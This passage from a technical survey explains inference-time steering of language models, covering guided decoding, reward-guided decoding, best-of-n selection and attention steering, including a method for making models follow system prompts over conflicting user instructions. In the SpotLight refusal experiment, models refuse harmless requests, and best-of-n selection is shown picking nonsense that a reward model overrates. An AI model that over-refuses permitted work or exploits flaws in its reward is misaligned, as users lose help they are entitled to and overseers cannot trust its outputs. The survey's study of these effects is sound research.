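The sum runs over the wanted label and its opposite. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for text that begins "The painting". The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. If both labels are equally likely at the start, the factor is $0.1/0.11 = 0.909$ for "good" and $0.03/0.08 = 0.375$ for "of". Generation with *GeDi* took 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 for the base model alone.

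*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property. The training data consists of every prefix of each labelled text, with the full text's label. During generation, the classifier scores only the base model's 200 most likely next tokens. The method can combine several properties by adding the logarithms of their classifiers' probabilities, provided that the properties are roughly independent.

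The hardest test of FUDGE was to complete the couplets that end Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first line of each. The second line had to keep the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence, and FUDGE used a separate classifier for each requirement. GPT-2 Medium never met all three unaided. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, although FUDGE raised perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9. The automatic check was narrow, since Shakespeare's own lines passed it only 45% of the time.

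Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two extra language models: an expert, fine-tuned on text with the property, and an anti-expert, fine-tuned on text with the opposite property. The program adds the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

$$P' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

Here $z$, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is the control strength. If the expert's logit for "cold" is 0.75 higher than the anti-expert's and their logits for "hot" and "salty" are equal, a strength of 2 adds 1.5 to the base model's logit for "cold" and leaves the other two unchanged. The program first truncates the base model's distribution, so the extra models can't bring back tokens that have a low probability under the base model.

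With each extra model trained on about 4,000 film reviews, the method made 94.46% of GPT-2's continuations of neutral openings positive, up from 50.02%. For openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the share rose from 0% to 36.42%, while perplexity rose from 29.28 to 45.83. Both extra models matter. When Liu and colleagues used the base model itself as the expert, only 4.43% of the continuations of negative openings were positive. The method also worked on a GPT-3 model through an interface that revealed only the 100 most likely tokens.

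| Method | Source of the factor | Extra work per token | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | One small language model, run with two labels | Two runs of the small model | 0.095 seconds per token instead of 0.060 |
| FUDGE | A classifier for unfinished texts | Scores for up to 200 candidates | At most 15 minutes per test set on one graphics processor |
| DExperts | An expert and an anti-expert | One run of each | 2.97 times the base model's time if all three models are the same size |

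The last figure comes from *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which also reports 3.05 times the memory use. Smaller experts reduce this overhead and still work. With GPT-2 Small as both experts, 31.64% of the continuations of negative openings were positive, not far below the 36.42% with GPT-2 Large.

### Replacing the second model with word counts

All three methods require a trained auxiliary model. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, replace it with a table of token statistics. Their method, SWAI, first counts how often each token $v$ occurs in texts with the wanted property ($c_r$) and in texts without it ($c_{\neg r}$). The score is the difference between the token's log-odds in the two collections, divided by an estimate of its standard error:

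$$s(v) = \ln\frac{c_r + \alpha_v}{N_r + \alpha_0 - c_r - \alpha_v} - \ln\frac{c_{\neg r} + \alpha_v}{N_{\neg r} + \alpha_0 - c_{\neg r} - \alpha_v}$$

$$z(v) = \frac{s(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_r + \alpha_v} + \dfrac{1}{c_{\neg r} + \alpha_v}}}$$

$N_r$ and $N_{\neg r}$ are the total numbers of tokens in the collections, $\alpha_v$ is a small constant that prevents problems with zero counts, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these constants over the vocabulary.

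Dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. Suppose "cold" occurs 30 times in 10,000 tokens of summer menus and 10 times in 10,000 tokens of other menus. Without the smoothing constants, the difference in log-odds is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.365, so the score is 3.0. If the counts were 3 and 1, the difference would be almost the same, but the score would be only 0.95.

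At each step, the program takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that score highest in the table. Limiting the choice to these 100 keeps the program from favouring words that are typical of the property but make no sense in context. The method adds only a table lookup and some additions, so the extra computation per token is negligible.

An and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one task, the models rewrote news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. In the other, they rewrote requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o classified each output.

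| Task and model | Accuracy, prompting | Accuracy, SWAI | Perplexity, prompting | Perplexity, SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, 8B | 37.11% | 84.53% | 11.99 | 8.88 |
| Reading level, 1B | 28.87% | 71.11% | 13.49 | 12.48 |
| Politeness, 8B | 56.70% | 77.20% | 18.58 | 25.92 |
| Politeness, 1B | 49.48% | 79.20% | 38.81 | 31.85 |

The lead in accuracy is large, but prompting was at a disadvantage because neither model had been instruction-tuned, or trained to do what a prompt asks. With three reading levels, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and prompting did barely better than that on the larger model and worse on the smaller. The experiment therefore shows that word statistics can control a model that doesn't follow instructions well, but not that they beat a good prompt on a model that does. In the AxBench tests of Wu and colleagues, prompting beat most other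 methods. On politeness, the larger model's text also became less predictable, with a perplexity of 25.92 instead of 18.58.

The comparison with older methods has problems too. DExperts scored 35.06% on reading level with the larger model, but its published precision and recall are what it would get if every test text had the same target level. SWAI's headline accuracy of 84.53% came from a strength of 1.5, the best of four tried on the same task. Accuracy was 64.67% at a strength of 1.0 and also lower at 2.0 and 2.5, so the method may need tuning for each new task.

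Using an AI judge seems to be a smaller problem. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second AI judge, accuracy on reading level was 85.19%. Three human raters recognised the intended level less often, in 78.43% of elementary texts, 62.75% of intermediate texts and 72.55% of advanced texts, but still far more often than chance. The gains depend on the word statistics and not just on disturbing the logits. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the table for advanced texts with an elementary target, accuracy at the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

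In a third test, on toxicity, SWAI had a recall of 38.5%, which means that the judge found toxicity in 38.5% of the texts that were meant to be toxic. This measures how well the method produces toxic text on request and gives little evidence of how well it prevents toxic text. The accuracy figures in this test aren't comparable across methods, because the share of texts with a toxic target seems to vary between them.

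### Subtracting one set of logits from another

The difference between two logit vectors can also improve text when nobody has labelled examples of the wanted property. Contrastive decoding, from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compares a large model with a small one of the same family. Small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so a token that the large model likes much more than the small one does is probably a good choice. The score of a token is

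$$\ln p_{\text{large}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \ln p_{\text{small}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

On its own, this score can rank a meaningless token too high and a correct one too low. In one example, the large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. The ratio of these tiny probabilities was so large that the token got the highest score of all. After the first half of "unicorn", both models gave the second half a probability close to 0.99, so the correct token scored almost zero.

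Li and colleagues solve both problems by considering only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's. This excludes "NetMessage", and the second half of "unicorn" is the only candidate left. Min-p later used the same rule.

They tested the method with OPT-13B as the large model and a small model about a hundredth of its size. The method needed no training and added little computing time. Averaged over all their tests, human raters chose its text as the more coherent 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling. However, its vocabulary was somewhat less varied.

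Context-aware decoding runs one model twice, with and without a document that the answer should rely on. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) proposed it for cases where a model ignores the document and repeats what it learned in training. The new logits are

$$z' = z_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose a menu lists the soup as cold, and reading it raises the logit of "cold" from 1 to 2 without affecting "hot" or "salty". "Hot" and "cold" are then equally likely, at 0.468 each. With $\alpha = 1$, the program adds the increase again, which raises the logit of "cold" to 3 and its probability to 0.705. This method is a form of guided decoding in which the document takes the place of the property $a$, because by Bayes' rule the ratio of a token's probabilities with and without the document is proportional to the probability of the document given the text.

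Estimates of the extra computation differ. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) says the method takes twice as much computation as normal generation, because each token takes two runs of the model. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) counts the tokens the model processes. The second run leaves out the document, so a document of 2,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 200 take 2,440 tokens instead of 2,220, or about 10% more. The computation doubles mainly when the document is short.

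Exaggerating the document's influence can make the output worse when the model didn't need the document. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) therefore selects which logits to use at each step. When the distributions with and without the document are similar, it uses the logits without the document if the model is confident and those with the document if the model is uncertain.

### Rewards and choosing among finished texts

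A property doesn't have to be either present or absent. A reward model is a network that rates a text with a number, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of replies. ARGS, a method that Yuan and colleagues tested, uses such ratings to guide decoding. It scores each candidate token $v$ as

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

where the first term is the base model's output for the token, $r$ is the reward for the text so far with the token added, and $w$ is the control strength, here 1.5. A token whose reward is 1 higher than the others' therefore gets the same push of 1.5 as "cold" did earlier. Training a model on rewards with a KL penalty leads to a closely related distribution over whole texts.

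Ideally, $r$ would be a value function, which estimates the average reward the finished text will get if the base model continues from this point. FUDGE's classifier is a value function for a reward that is 1 if the finished text has the property and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained only on finished replies may misjudge a fragment, for example when a helpful reply opens with a blunt correction.

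With a reward model as large as the base model (7 billion parameters), ARGS took 2.07 to 2.14 times as long as normal generation. Yuan and colleagues reduced the extra time by adding a small set of trainable parameters to the base model without changing its normal output. The enlarged model predicts the reward and the next token in a single run. It took 1.03 times as long as the base model with greedy decoding and reached an average reward of 4.916, compared with 5.026 for ARGS and 3.981 for the base model.

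Best-of-$n$ selection is simpler. The program generates $n$ complete texts, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. This method needs no access to the logits and can score each text as a whole, but it requires $n$ times as much computation as generating one text, plus the computation for scoring.

Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the base model, and a short calculation shows how close. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given output. This output wins if the other $n-1$ all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. If no two outputs have the same score, the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs:

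$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Language models can produce the same text twice and scores can tie, so in practice the formula gives an upper bound. For ten texts the bound is 1.40, not much more than the divergence caused by forbidding the single word "hot".

A small divergence doesn't protect against scoring errors. Suppose one text in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model rates above everything else. A single sample will almost never be nonsense, but best-of-n selects the nonsense whenever it appears among the candidates.

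| Texts generated | Upper bound on the KL divergence | Chance that the nonsense wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% |

Beyond some point, searching harder for a high reward makes the text worse, which is called over-optimisation. Best-of-n works because a long enough search finds rare excellent answers, but the same search also finds rare answers that the reward model overrates. How soon the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how common these errors are, and you can't tell from the reward alone when that has happened.

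The results for ARGS show why a second judge is useful, because similar gains in reward came with quite different gains in quality as judged by GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues measured average reward with the same reward model that guided the decoding, and the reward rose by about one point with each of greedy decoding, top-k and nucleus sampling. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the guided answers with the base model's, on a scale where the base model scores 50%. ARGS scored 64.33% with greedy decoding, but only 54.33% with top-k and 53.97% with nucleus sampling.

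### Why strong control ruins the text

Guided decoding that pushes too hard can cause what Zhong and colleagues call attribute collapse. Beyond a critical control strength, the text still has the chosen property but its fluency falls rapidly. One negative book review they generated with DExperts degenerated into variations on "waste of time".

In their explanation, the factors for "good" and "of" after "The painting" are 0.909 and 0.375. At a control strength of 1, the push favours "good" over "of" by a ratio of 2.4. At a strength of 10, the ratio is $2.42^{10}$, or about 7,000, which outweighs the base model's strong preference for "of", and the text continues "The painting good". A strong push can therefore exclude ordinary words that a sentence needs, such as "of", because they carry no sentiment.

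Their remedy, Air-Decoding, replaces each probability $p$ from the positive and negative models with $-1/\ln p$ before computing the factor. This keeps the order of the tokens but narrows the gaps. The factors become 0.667 for "good" and 0.460 for "of", and the ratio at a strength of 10 drops to about 40.

With GPT-2 Medium as the base model, the methods compare as follows on controlling sentiment. Human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5.

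| Method | Texts with the right sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94.23% | 169.86 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.74% | 51.99 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.82% | 26.66 | 3.96 |

The remedy works on this task, but the explanation is incomplete. Zhong and colleagues ran their method at a strength of 140, where even the narrower gap between "good" and "of" would give a ratio of more than $10^{22}$. They acknowledge that they haven't established the fundamental reason it works.

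Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute the problem more to where the push is applied than to how strong it is. They asked for text on a military topic that began "The potato". Where the base model was likely to produce a word like "crops" or "vegetables", the control forced in a military one, and the text called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons". This text came from PPLM, which pushes the hidden activations, so the problem isn't limited to changes at the output.

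Their solution weakens the push where the base model gives little probability to words related to the property and strengthens it where such words fit. Perplexity then rose less steeply as the text became more positive, with the slope falling from 82.23 to 36.48 for GeDi, from 72.47 to 17.68 for FUDGE and from 64.50 to 29.75 for DExperts. However, average perplexity hardly changed, and the test used only two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful".

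The two explanations are compatible. A strong push does the most damage where the sentence needs a word unrelated to the property, and both remedies reduce the push there. Limiting SWAI to 100 candidates also helps, but its accuracy still fell when the push exceeded 1.5.

### What a push on single tokens cannot do

A fixed push takes no account of what the rest of the text needs. SWAI, for example, gives a word the same score at the start of a sentence as at the end. FUDGE does better because its classifier estimates how the text will turn out. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" after exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. It still chose one token at a time and relied entirely on the classifier to look ahead. With an exact classifier and no limit on the candidate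 tokens, FUDGE would sample from exactly the right distribution over whole texts, but a real classifier gives only an estimate.

A push also can't supply information that is in neither the base model nor the estimator. If the base model assigns five dates the same probability and the estimator doesn't distinguish the right one, all five get the same factor and their probabilities stay equal. Context-aware decoding can help with facts only because the document contains them. One of the elementary texts that An and colleagues print, about the Amazon, uses suitably simple words but says that rainforests exist outside Africa, in "other parts of Africa". The base model might have made the same mistake without the push, but a table of word counts can't correct it.

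Some properties can be judged only once the text is complete, such as whether a summary covers every main point or whether a story's ending fits its beginning. Early in the text, even a good classifier will give nearly the same estimate for every candidate token, so the push has almost no effect. By the time the estimates differ, the model may already have written the part that causes the problem. Best-of-n can select for these properties because it scores finished texts, but it can only choose among the texts the model writes. If one text in ten has the property, ten attempts will produce at least one such text 65% of the time. If one in a thousand does, the figure is 1%. Guided decoding could make suitable texts more common among the attempts. Yang and Klein expect this combination to improve quality but require more computation, although they didn't test it in any depth.

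## Changing which earlier text the model attends to

Guided decoding changes the odds of the next token only after the network has computed them. By then, an instruction in the prompt may have had too little influence. Suppose a restaurant's assistant has the instruction "Recommend only cold soups", followed by a long menu and a customer's question. If the attention heads give nearly all their weight to the menu and the question, the model may recommend a hot soup. Attention steering raises the weight of the instruction's tokens while the model runs, so the heads copy more information from them.

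### A bias before the softmax

Attention steering adds a bias $b_j$ to the scores of the chosen tokens, where $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ is a head's score for position $j$ before the softmax:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + b_j}}{\sum_t e^{s_{it} + b_t}} = \frac{m_j\, a_{ij}}{\sum_t m_t\, a_{it}}, \qquad m_j = e^{b_j}$$

As with logits, adding a bias to the chosen tokens' attention scores before the softmax is the same as multiplying their attention weights and renormalising. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as interchangeable.

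If a span of text holds a share $\psi$ of a head's attention and all its tokens get the same multiplier $m$, its new share is

$$\psi' = \frac{m\psi}{m\psi + 1 - \psi}$$

If an instruction holds 10% of the attention, a multiplier of 5 (a bias of 1.61) raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The rest of the prompt still has 0.9, so the total is 1.4, and after renormalisation the instruction has 36% and the rest has 64%. With a multiplier of 19 (a bias of 2.94), the instruction has 1.9 out of 2.8, or 68%, and the rest has 32%.

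The attention weights of the chosen tokens stay in the same proportions to one another, and so do the weights of the other tokens. The instruction gains attention only by taking it from the menu and the question, so boosting every token equally would change nothing. These percentages describe one head at one step. A change in an early layer alters what later layers compute, so the effect on the finished text is hard to predict from the multiplier alone.

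### Which heads to steer, and how hard

Three methods use this calculation in different ways. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the oldest, PASTA. It multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the marked span by 0.01. After renormalisation, this is the same as multiplying the span's weight by 100.

PASTA applies this very strong push only to selected heads. To find them, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. They ranked the heads by the results on each task and kept those near the top on all four. On LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, steering 50 to 100 of them worked best.

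In one task, the model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation as a JSON record. Emphasising that request raised the share of valid records from 60.00% to 96.64%, compared with 84.85% for a prompt with three worked examples. Steering all the attention heads instead gave worse results than the ordinary prompt. LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023 and wasn't instruction-tuned, so these gains are weak evidence of how much the method would help current models.

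*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which can steer every attention head and adjusts the strength for each. The user sets a target share of attention, $\psi^*$, for the marked span. If a head gives the span a smaller share, $\psi$, SpotLight adds a bias of $\ln(\psi^*/\psi)$ to the span's attention scores. Otherwise, it leaves the head unchanged. For a current share of 10% and a target of 30%, the bias is $\ln 3$, which multiplies the span's attention weights by 3 before normalization.

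Other papers describe SpotLight as enforcing a minimum share, but the formula doesn't quite do that. Multiplying 0.1 by 3 gives 0.3, but the other tokens still have 0.9, so the new share is $0.3/1.2$, or 25%. Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the general result:

$$\psi' = \frac{\psi^*}{1 + \psi^* - \psi}$$

Whenever the program intervenes, the new share falls somewhat short of the target. For a target of 30%, it always ends up between 23% and 30%. In the example, a multiplier of 3.86 would have reached exactly 30%.

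InstABoost, introduced in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), is the simplest of the three. It adds one constant bias to the instruction's attention scores in every head and layer. The table shows the effect of the three rules on heads that start with different shares of attention on the instruction.

| Method | Heads it steers | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
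|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, multiplier 100 | Selected ones | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | All below the target | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| InstABoost, multiplier 5 | All | 5% | 36% | 83% |

SpotLight makes the largest changes to the heads that attend least to the instruction. This makes sense if those heads should be using the instruction, but some may serve another purpose, such as copying names from the menu. InstABoost hardly changes those heads, so Guardieiro and colleagues consider it unnecessary to select heads. Their finding seems to conflict with PASTA's poor results when applied to all heads. The most likely explanation is that Guardieiro and colleagues used a weaker intervention, trying multipliers only up to 20.

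They support the constant bias with a simplified model of attention, in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules and every rule that applies gets equal weight. With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and a multiplier of 5, the weight of each competing rule falls from 1/10 to 1/14. A competing rule then needs 1.4 times its former strength to override the instruction. The simplified model also predicts that too large a bias will suppress rules the answer needs. In a small network trained on logical inference, a bias of 2.5 made the instruction harder to override and lowered accuracy on ordinary problems only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

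### What the boost achieves

SpotLight has the broadest test of the three. Venkateswaran and Contractor used seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and a target of 10% throughout. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, the models followed every instruction in an average of 43% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it. SpotLight made no difference to how well the models met requirements such as being helpful or supportive, which probably depends more on a model's abilities than on whether it attends to the request.

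They also compared their bias with scaling the weights after the softmax, which did much worse at high targets. The algebra above shows that the two are identical if the multipliers are the same and the program renormalises, so the two versions must have used different multipliers or treated the remaining weights differently.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model from 2024. Each figure is the share of outputs that showed the requested behaviour or, for question answering, the share of answers that were correct.

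| Method | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

The instruction accounts for most of the improvement over the bare model. InstABoost adds a clear gain on emotion and a smaller one on persona, where the confidence intervals overlap slightly. It makes no difference to question answering, and its small loss on toxicity is well within the margin of error. SpotLight scores higher than the plain instruction on emotion but lower on the other three tasks. InstABoost looks like the safest of the three methods, at least on this model.

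An easier way to emphasize part of a prompt is to mark the text itself. Asterisks around the request lowered LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON records from 60.00% to 18.55%, perhaps because such marks were rare in its training data. Newer models respond better. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), double asterisks around the most informative sentence of each biography raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy in naming the occupation from 85.22% to 90.94%, compared with 88.46% for PASTA. A study of attention steering should therefore include a marked-up prompt among its baselines.

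### Fluent text that doesn't answer the question

Too strong a boost usually leaves the text readable but makes it less relevant. Guardieiro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "How do you define art?" with an instruction to sound sad. With SpotLight at a target of 20%, the model gave a sad definition of art. At 40%, it wrote only about feeling sad, and an AI judge rated the answer 0 out of 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency. Activation steering at high strength made the model repeat phrases about loss and grief in a loop, which scored 0 for both relevance and fluency.

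The answer becomes less relevant because any attention the instruction gains comes from the question. The text probably stays fluent because the head still writes a weighted average of vectors from the prompt, whereas an added steering vector can push the activations outside the range the later layers learned to handle. Guardieiro and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it directly.

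InstABoost kept a relevance score of 2 on the art question even with a multiplier of 19. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SpotLight, though, because Guardieiro and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise success while keeping average fluency at 1 or higher. They set no minimum for relevance, where SpotLight tends to fail.

A similar problem appears in the JSON task. Steering GPT-J, another older model, with PASTA raised the share of valid records from 28.83% to 91.50%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25.09% to 18.63%. Measuring only the format would have missed this drop. The marked span included the request for JSON but not the biography, so the model often produced valid JSON with the wrong occupation.

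Refusals can become too broad in the same way. Venkateswaran and Contractor marked a system prompt that listed forbidden topics. As they raised SpotLight's target, models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones that used alarming words. Under PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless request. Instruction tuning can also cause such problems by reducing a model's attention to its context.

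The share of attention is also a poor measure of success. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of a prompt. Writing the answer in capitals and the rest of the text in lower case increased attention to the answer in every non-reasoning language model they tested, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In reasoning models, the thinking phase before the answer weakened the effect. The output of a steering method therefore needs to be tested even when measurements confirm that attention has moved.

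### Why editing the weights is slow

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, each head computes about $n^2/2$ attention weights. A straightforward program stores them in an $n \times n$ matrix. At 4,362 tokens the matrix has 19 million entries, or about 38 MB per head at two bytes each. Moving this much data in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by computing the scores, the softmax and the weighted average in one routine. It processes the keys and values in small blocks and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full matrix in memory. A method that edits the attention weights after the softmax needs that matrix, so the program has to go back to the slower way of computing attention.

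Li and colleagues tested PASTA on Qwen3-8B with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. It raised the time per example from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and peak memory for a batch of ten from 27.63 to 50.75 GB. Zeng and colleagues found that steering the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time per token by a factor of 2.4, from 10.3 to 24.7 milliseconds. Venkateswaran and Contractor report much smaller delays for SpotLight, between 14% and 33% on the same model, but they ran it without batching or other optimisations, so their baseline was already slower.

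A constant bias doesn't strictly need the matrix. If the program appends a 1 to every query and $b_j\sqrt{d}$ to every key, the ordinary formula gives

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j + b_j\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij} + b_j$$

which is the biased score. A fused kernel that accepted the longer vectors could therefore run InstABoost at close to full speed. SpotLight is harder to adapt, because the program needs each head's current share before it can work out the bias.

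### Editing the keys

SEKA, the method that Li and colleagues propose, also works through the keys, but it keeps their length. Before the kernel runs, the program changes the key of each marked token:

$$k'_j = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^{+}P^{+}k_j + g^{-}P^{-}k_j\right)$$

$P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are matrices that keep only the part of a key lying in certain directions, and $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ set the control strength. To find the directions, Li and colleagues gave a model the same passage with no question, with a question the passage answers and with an unrelated question. They compared the passage tokens' keys in the no-question case with their keys in each of the other two, using singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the two sets of keys vary together. $P^{+}$ keeps the strongest directions from the comparison with the relevant question, and $P^{-}$ keeps the weakest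 from the comparison with the unrelated one.

The resulting bias depends on the query as well as the key. Suppose a key is $(1, 2)$ and the edit doubles its first entry. For a query of $(3, 1)$, the product of query and key rises from 5 to 8, so the token gets more attention. For a query of $(-3, 1)$, the product falls from $-1$ to $-4$, so the token gets less. The method therefore works well only if the queries that should attend to the marked text point in the learned directions.

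SEKA edits only the attention heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and unrelated questions. These are mostly in the middle and later layers. The selection matters a great deal. On a task that required replacing "he" and "she" with "they", Qwen3-4B scored 93.14 without steering and 95.18 with SEKA. When SEKA used random directions and did not select heads, the score fell to 41.98.

The gains were largest on prompts that state an old fact and then a new one, such as a change in an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues marked the new fact and counted how often the model gave it a higher probability than the old one. With SEKA, the share for Qwen3-14B rose from 37.56% to 98.92%, compared with 76.84% for PASTA. SEKA took 0.58 seconds per example in the speed test, 0.03 more than the unmodified model, and needed almost no extra memory. A variant that blends several sets of directions to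 suit each prompt took 0.82 seconds.

Another test placed the answer to a question in one of 30 passages. Language models often miss information in the middle of a long text, but steering attention towards the middle passages made the model better at finding answers there than at the ends. Steering it towards all the passages didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it slightly worse. Emphasis depends on contrast with the rest of the text, so the user needs at least a rough idea of where the important part is.

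### Scaling the cached values

V-Steer, from Zeng and colleagues, leaves queries, keys and attention weights alone and edits the values. It is meant for prompts in which two instructions conflict and one should take priority, usually the operator's system prompt over the user's message. Call the tokens of the first instruction $A$ and those of the second $B$. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The model processes the prompt once. The program keeps the attention weights $a_{h,t}$, the cached values $v_{h,t}$ and the logits for the first token of the reply.
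2. The program takes the most likely first token, $\hat{y}$. In a conflict this is often the token that the wrong instruction calls for, such as the first word of a French reply when the system prompt demands English.
3. For each head $h$, it calculates how much each instruction adds directly to the logit of $\hat{y}$. For $A$ this is

$$\phi_{h,A} = \sum_{t \in A} a_{h,t}\; r_{\hat{y}} \cdot \left(W_{O,h}\, v_{h,t}\right)$$

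   where $W_{O,h}$ is the head's output matrix and $r_{\hat{y}}$ is the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit of $\hat{y}$. The formula for $B$ is the same.
4. If $\phi_{h,B}$ exceeds $\phi_{h,A}$ by more than a small margin, the program selects the head. In the selected heads it multiplies the cached values of $A$ by 3.5 and those of $B$ by 0.25.
5. The model writes its reply with the edited KV cache.

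The calculation in step 3 ignores normalisation and what later layers do with a head's output, but it seems good enough for choosing heads. A version using the full gradient gave almost the same accuracy. Steering only the heads V-Steer left out gave 5.4%, lower than the 6.8% without steering.

Scaling a value by $m_t$ has the same effect on the head's output as scaling its attention weight, except that nothing is renormalised:

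$$o_h = \sum_t a_{h,t}\,(m_t\, v_{h,t}) = \sum_t (m_t\, a_{h,t})\, v_{h,t}$$

Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the system instruction, 20% to the user's conflicting one and 70% to the rest of the prompt. With the same multipliers, the two kinds of steering give these effective weights:

| | System instruction | User's instruction | Rest of the prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
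| Reweighted attention | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Scaled values | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

With scaled values, the rest of the prompt keeps its 0.70. The proportions are the same in both cases, so the head writes a vector in the same direction that is 1.10 times as long. The difference is small in this example but becomes large when a head gives nearly all its attention to one span. If the user's instruction has 100% of the attention, reweighting does nothing, because the weights must still add up to 1, while scaling the values cuts the head's output to a quarter.

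The program makes the edit once, and every token of the reply then uses the changed cache. Fused kernels work as usual. Generation took 10.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.3 without steering.

### When system and user instructions conflict

Zeng and colleagues first tested V-Steer on Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user's request conflict, for example when one requires capitals and the other lower case. A program checks whether each reply follows the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of replies that do, for the shorter instructions in one of the benchmark's two prompt formats. In the second column, the system prompt also includes an instruction to always follow its constraint.

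| Model | No steering | Emphatic wording | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 10.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 11.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9 | 31.7 | 92.0 |

Across all the settings, the models followed the system prompt 4% to 18% of the time without steering and 70% to 92% with V-Steer. Stronger wording barely changed which heads favoured the user's instruction. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt 58% to 79% of the time when its attention weights were steered instead. That comparison applied PASTA's formula either to all heads or to the heads V-Steer selects, so it didn't test PASTA with its own selection of heads.

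The second benchmark, IHEval, is broader and closer to real use, and its conflicts also involve earlier turns and tool output. Zeng and colleagues used it to compare V-Steer with HieraCRO, which trains the model on many pairs of system and user instructions. The added reminder is a prompt that states which source has priority.

| Model | No steering | HieraCRO | V-Steer | V-Steer with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
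| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
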